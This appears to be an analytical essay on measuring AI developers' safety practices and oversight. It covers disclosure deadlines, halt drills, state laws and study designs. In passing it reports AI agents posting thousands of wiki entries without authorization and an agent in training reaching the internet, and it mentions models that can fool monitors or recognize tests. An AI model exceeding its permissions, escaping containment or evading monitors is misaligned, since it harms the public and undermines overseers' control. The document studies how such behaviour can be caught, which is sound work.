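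Proficiency testing can show which evaluator is better even when there are few evaluators, because the result depends more on the number of test models. Suppose one evaluator can detect 90 percent of planted faults and another 70 percent. If each examined 50 faulty models, there would be about a 70 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. The organizer would then know which evaluator to visit, but with so few to compare, it could only hypothesize about why that one was better.

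## What a study of AI organizations could measure, and how to build it

An organizer can test an AI evaluator by giving it a model with planted faults and counting how many the evaluator finds. No single test would cover everything a developer does to keep its models safe, so a study of developers needs several measures. Each should be precise enough that two people with the same records would reach the same answer. The table lists eight candidates. All of them measure a developer's processes, so high scores would not prove that its models do less harm.

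| Measure | Source, and who could verify it | How a developer could game it | Evidence that it predicts safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release: who has it, and how often leaders accept advice to delay | Release records; an auditor | Discourage staff from advising delay | Accident cases such as *Challenger* |
| Time to disclosure: days from incident to discovery, and from discovery to publication | Internal logs; an auditor or regulator | Keep cases "under investigation" | No direct evidence |
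| Outside testing: share of releases that outsiders tested beforehand | Model documentation; the testers | Allow only a short test of an early version | Indirect: testers do find faults |
| Commitments: shares kept, missed and weakened | Archived policies; anyone, if the promise is public | Promise little, or promise vaguely | No direct evidence |
| Whistleblowing: the rules, and what happened to people who used them | Policies, contracts, court records; a regulator | Publish a good policy and ignore it | No direct evidence |
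| Staff survey: share who would raise a concern and expect action | Anonymous answers; an outside survey firm | Press staff for good answers | Modest correlations in other industries |
| Safety staff: share of technical staff, and yearly turnover | Payroll records; an auditor | Relabel other staff | Weak: stable teams on safer hospital wards |
| Time to halt: from a model's first improper action to its last | System logs; an outsider running surprise drills | Time only the final step | A faster halt limits harm, but by an unknown amount |

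### Who can stop a release

Who has the power to stop a release may be the most informative of these measures, because that power matters most when safety conflicts with money. Public documents only partly show who holds it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached risk threshold to the decision to release.

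If safety staff have never used their power to delay a release, it may be because no release was bad enough or because they knew the leaders would refuse. An auditor could learn more by counting how often safety staff advised a delay and how often the leaders agreed. Suppose that over two years the safety staff at one company advise ten delays and get seven, while at another they advise one and get it. The second company's leaders agreed every time, but its staff may have learned not to ask. To find out, the auditor could read the test results for a few releases that nobody opposed and judge whether safety staff should have advised a delay.

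This requires the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, including governance records and staff interviews. The definition of a release should also cover wide use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins instead of afterward.

### Time from incident to disclosure

In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

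OpenAI then set itself deadlines. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case. The company promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually involving other organizations, can take longer. Four days after this announcement, an agent in training reached the internet, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on the fifth business day. That is a good start, but one case is little evidence of how the company will treat a more embarrassing one.

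The time a company takes to discover an incident matters too. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six incidents the company disclosed in September as behavior observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the October before. If both are right, OpenAI took about five months to notice at least one of them. A measure that started at discovery would leave out that delay.

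The share of all incidents published within 30 days is a fairer measure of disclosure speed than the average delay, which omits incidents that a company never discloses. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One publishes all ten after 20 days, while the other publishes two after 5 days and hides the rest. The second developer has the shorter average delay, but it published only 20 percent of its incidents within 30 days, compared with 100 percent for the first. Only someone who can read the companies' internal logs could calculate this share.

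### Outside tests and promises

California's SB 53 makes it easier to measure how often outsiders test models. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. But recording only whether outsiders took part would treat two days with an early version the same as a month with the final one. A stricter measure would count a release only if the testers had the version the company meant to release, finished early enough for the company to fix what they found, and were free to publish. The testers could confirm all three.

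Researchers who score companies on their commitments need to fix the list of commitments at the start. If a company makes 20 promises in January, drops 5 in June and keeps the other 15, by December it will have kept all its current promises but only 75 percent of the original ones. SB 53 also helps, because it requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days.

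Conditional promises are harder to score. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if a model reaches its Critical level of risk, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the promise requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to have them in place. OpenAI also decides when a model has reached the Critical level. In July some AI safety experts suspected that its models had already reached it, and the company has since rated two models Critical for cyber risk. To score the promise, an auditor would need to establish when the evidence first justified a Critical rating and which safeguards OpenAI had specified by then.

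### Whistleblowing, staff surveys and staffing

A company's record on whistleblowing matters more than its written rules. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy reasonable but thinks Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticize the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. A company can ban leaks and still strongly protect employees who go to a regulator. But where companies restrict leaks or public criticism, a lack of public complaints is poor evidence that staff have no concerns.

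An auditor could record how long the company took to respond to each formal concern, and check whether the people who raised concerns were as likely as colleagues in similar jobs to still work there a year later. There would usually be too few cases to prove retaliation, but a pattern over several years would be worth investigating.

An anonymous survey can reach employees who would never make a formal complaint. It also has the best evidence of the eight measures, from research on nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. But the results can depend heavily on who answers. *Using a Positive Deviance Approach to Influence the Culture of Patient Safety*, the study of randomly selected hospital wards, illustrates the problem. Between the first two surveys, positive answers on the control wards fell from 79 to 73 percent, which made the program on the other wards look effective, but participation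 on the control wards also rose from 32 to 81 percent.

If the same 32 percent answered both times and nobody changed their mind, the whole decline could be explained by newcomers giving positive answers only 68 percent of the time. That is close to the 69 percent on the wards that got the program, so the culture on the control wards may not have worsened.

A survey of AI developers should publish its participation rate and treat a low one as a warning. Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to rate it favorably. In a small safety team, colleagues may also be able to guess who wrote what. An outside firm should therefore keep the individual answers and publish nothing about very small groups. OpenAI has protocols for discussions between its employees and the assessors it is letting into the company, so those assessors could distribute a survey there.

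The number of safety staff is less useful because companies define safety work differently. Turnover among safety staff is somewhat better, if researchers compare it with turnover among other technical staff at the same company. If 25 percent of the safety staff leave in a year and only 10 percent of the other technical staff do, something is probably wrong. But rivals may just be offering safety staff more money, so researchers would need to interview people who left.

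### How fast a company can halt a system

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That would be a large improvement on the company's response in September. The alarm came within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

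The two figures measure different things, because the 35 seconds start at the decision and the two and a half hours start at the alert. What matters for safety is the total:

time to notice + time to acknowledge + time to decide + time to halt

In September, the first two steps took about 15 minutes, and the last two together took nearly two and a half hours. If staff decided within five minutes and spent the rest of the time trying to stop the run, the new system would have cut the whole episode to about 20 minutes. If they spent two hours deciding, it would have saved less than half an hour.

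A surprise drill could measure the total time. An outside assessor would run a harmless program that imitates an agent exceeding its permissions, and record how long it stays active. The assessor would also count false alarms, since a company could get a short time by halting jobs too readily. California officials may eventually collect some of these data. Stan reports that the governor ordered them in September to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

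Control Room covers OpenAI's research workloads, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the company could halt a model that customers are using. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't halt the copies that other people run.

### Why incident counts mislead

Incident counts are missing from the table because they depend on candor as well as safety. A developer's published count is

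incidents × share noticed × share of those that staff report × share of those that the company publishes

Fear of blame can lower the count of published incidents as much as poor monitoring does. Suppose an AI company has 40 incidents a year and notices them all, but staff report only 20 percent because they fear blame. If the company publishes every report, its count is 8. If a new manager then halves the number of incidents and persuades staff to report 80 percent, the count doubles to 16 even though the company is safer.

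Comparisons between developers will probably have this bias for some time. OpenAI now has deadlines for disclosing its models' misbehavior, but Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

An auditor could partly correct for this by staging incidents, as in proficiency testing. If staff report 15 of 20 staged incidents, they probably report about 75 percent of real ones, so 24 reports of real incidents would suggest that about 32 occurred. The estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to notice than staged ones.

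Outsiders can use a simpler measure, the share of publicly known incidents that the company was the first to disclose. The wiki posts would count against OpenAI, and September's containment failure would count in its favor. But outsiders can discover only incidents that leave public traces. The researchers rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history, which they could not have done for an incident inside a company's own systems.

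### What new laws will reveal

New laws will produce a lot of public information about developers' practices but much less about their incidents. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework covering areas including internal governance, security and the use of outside assessors. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

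Incident reports mostly stay confidential. The table compares the main deadlines with OpenAI's voluntary one.

| Rule | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Anonymized totals each year, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after having good reason to believe there was one | Annual reports, from 2028 |
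| EU code of practice | 5 days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | Nothing directly, since reports go to the authorities |
| OpenAI's own framework | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | A report on each case |

The state's first report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will be of little use for comparing developers, because readers won't learn which models were involved in incidents (CalMatters, 2025). SB 53 also exempts incident reports, employees' complaints and developers' regular summaries of the risks of internal use from public records requests. However, state officials may send incident reports to the federal government, so a federal evaluator could in principle use them to compare named developers.

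The totals may also be very low, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control. It also covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The wiki posts probably would not qualify, and The Next Web notes that they do not fit the European categories cleanly either.

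New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, so the office could ask for more consistent data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. That makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. The 2028 date for the annual reports comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

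Illinois's SB 315 could matter more for research. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could collect most of the measures in the first table, but companies can be compared only if auditors define the measures the same way at each one and somebody can see all the results.

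All these rules share a weakness for anyone studying containment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties in California and Europe, applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal use, but September's failure involved a model still in training.

### Designs for few organizations

Nine developers are too few for a statistical comparison of companies, but each has many teams and several releases a year. Comparing releases from the same company removes differences in leaders, money and culture. Anthropic's sandbox tests showed plenty of variation to explain. But this design cannot test a practice that is the same across the company, such as its board's power to stop a release.

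Researchers can study company-wide practices by measuring outcomes before and after a change. They also need to follow companies that did not make the change, because otherwise an industry-wide improvement would look like an effect of the practice. Companies also tend to reform after an unusually bad period. OpenAI adopted its disclosure deadlines after a summer of incidents, and regression to the mean could make the following year look better whether or not the deadlines helped. Several measurements from before the bad period would show what was normal.

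Researchers could start with the twenty companies that agreed to publish safety policies and follow all of them, including any that go bankrupt or stop building frontier models. Leaving those out would introduce survivorship bias. Researchers should also save copies of each company's policies now, because a failed company's website may disappear.

The comparison group should include average performers. On the July 2026 AI Safety Index, that would mean comparing Anthropic with Meta, whose score is closest to the average, as well as with last-placed Mistral, which has no safety framework. A real study would choose both the outliers and the comparison group by results rather than by index scores.

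Researchers should publish their measures and predictions before seeing any results. A prediction made in advance protects against chance matches much better than a good explanation afterward. The people who score practices should also not know which companies did well. A simple way to ensure this is to score the practices first, lock the scores, and collect the safety results later. Removing names from documents won't work, since anyone who knows the field can recognize Anthropic's policy without its name.

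A single case can also be informative if researchers trace how a practice stopped a particular harm. They would look for records made at the time, such as alerts, messages and decisions, and ask what would have happened without the practice. The September alert evidently mattered, because it made people aware of the agent long before they halted it. But the automatic stop failed, so the case doesn't support the claim that such stops made OpenAI safer.

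Ideas that hold up in these studies still need a larger test, which could use the thousands of businesses, hospitals and public agencies that now use AI agents. These organizations do not train frontier models, but like developers, they have to decide what an agent may access, who can halt it and how staff report problems. A survey of 365 of them, the size of Bradley's hospital survey, could detect quite small effects. The results might not apply to developers, though, because a rule that works for a bank's customer service agent may fail with a model that can fool its monitors.

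### One study from start to finish

Suppose that researchers want to know why some developers' models have fewer serious faults after release. All the numbers below are invented.

The researchers first write down what counts as a serious fault. They then pay a neutral panel to spend the same number of hours attacking every new model in its first 90 days, so the results do not depend on what companies disclose. Over two years, a typical developer's models average five serious faults. One developer's models average three in each year, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

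Interviewers who have not seen these results visit that developer and two average ones. They find that the outlier gives outside testers four weeks with the final version of a model, while the others give them one week. The outlier also has more safety staff and a more cautious chief executive, so it is only a hypothesis that longer testing explains why it stands out.

To test it, the researchers pair similar releases from the same developer and toss a coin to decide which one gets four weeks of testing and which gets one week. A lottery is fair because evaluators don't have enough people to test every model for four weeks. The researchers leave the most dangerous models out of the study because those should always get the longer test.

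If *d* is the difference that the researchers hope to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, the number of pairs they need for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result is about

(2.8 × s / d)²

With a difference of two faults and a standard deviation of four, the study would need about 31 pairs. A more exact calculation for samples this small gives 34 pairs, or 68 releases. Nine developers, each with four suitable releases a year, would provide that many in about two years.

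Suppose the models with longer tests have two fewer serious faults on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.4. That would be strong evidence that longer tests help, because the coin toss rules out differences in management and culture. The researchers would also check whether testers found more faults in four weeks and whether developers fixed them before release. If developers had not fixed more faults, the result would be hard to explain and might be a fluke. As balancing measures, they would record how long the tests delayed each release and whether the models began refusing more harmless requests.

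If the researchers found no difference, developers may have ignored what the testers told them, or they may have used findings from one model to fix its partner, which would hide a real benefit. Even a clear success would not show whether longer tests prevent catastrophes, since those may come from faults unlike any the panel can find.

### Alternatives to studying outliers

Investigating failures is quicker because nobody has to work out which company is safest. An investigation of September's incident can establish why the automatic stop failed, and every developer can then check whether its own would work. But investigators who find weaknesses at the company that failed don't learn how many others share them and have been lucky. Legal trouble can also make people less candid. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that evidence about July's attack on Hugging Face be preserved, and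 California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

Experiments inside companies give better evidence about causes. In the hospital study whose surveys were sensitive to participation, infections fell from 5.0 to 2.1 per 1,000 patient-days on the three wards that tried positive deviance, and from 4.8 to 2.8 on the three control wards, during a hospital-wide hygiene campaign. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Without the control wards, the whole decline might have been credited to positive deviance. AI developers could run similar experiments on how to word alerts, how to review agents' work or how often to hold halt drills, but they could not sensibly randomize whether to pause a dangerous training run.

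The third alternative is to borrow standards from other industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to analyze in advance. A developer can fill in the documents without understanding the risks, so someone would still have to check whether safety cases make models safer.

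Borrowing from older industries makes the most sense for ordinary computer security. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents, and OpenAI concedes that its controls were inadequate. Developers don't need a study of outliers before adopting such controls. Outlier research is more useful for problems that older industries never faced, such as monitoring a model that may recognize when people are testing it, if some developer already handles the problem better than the rest.
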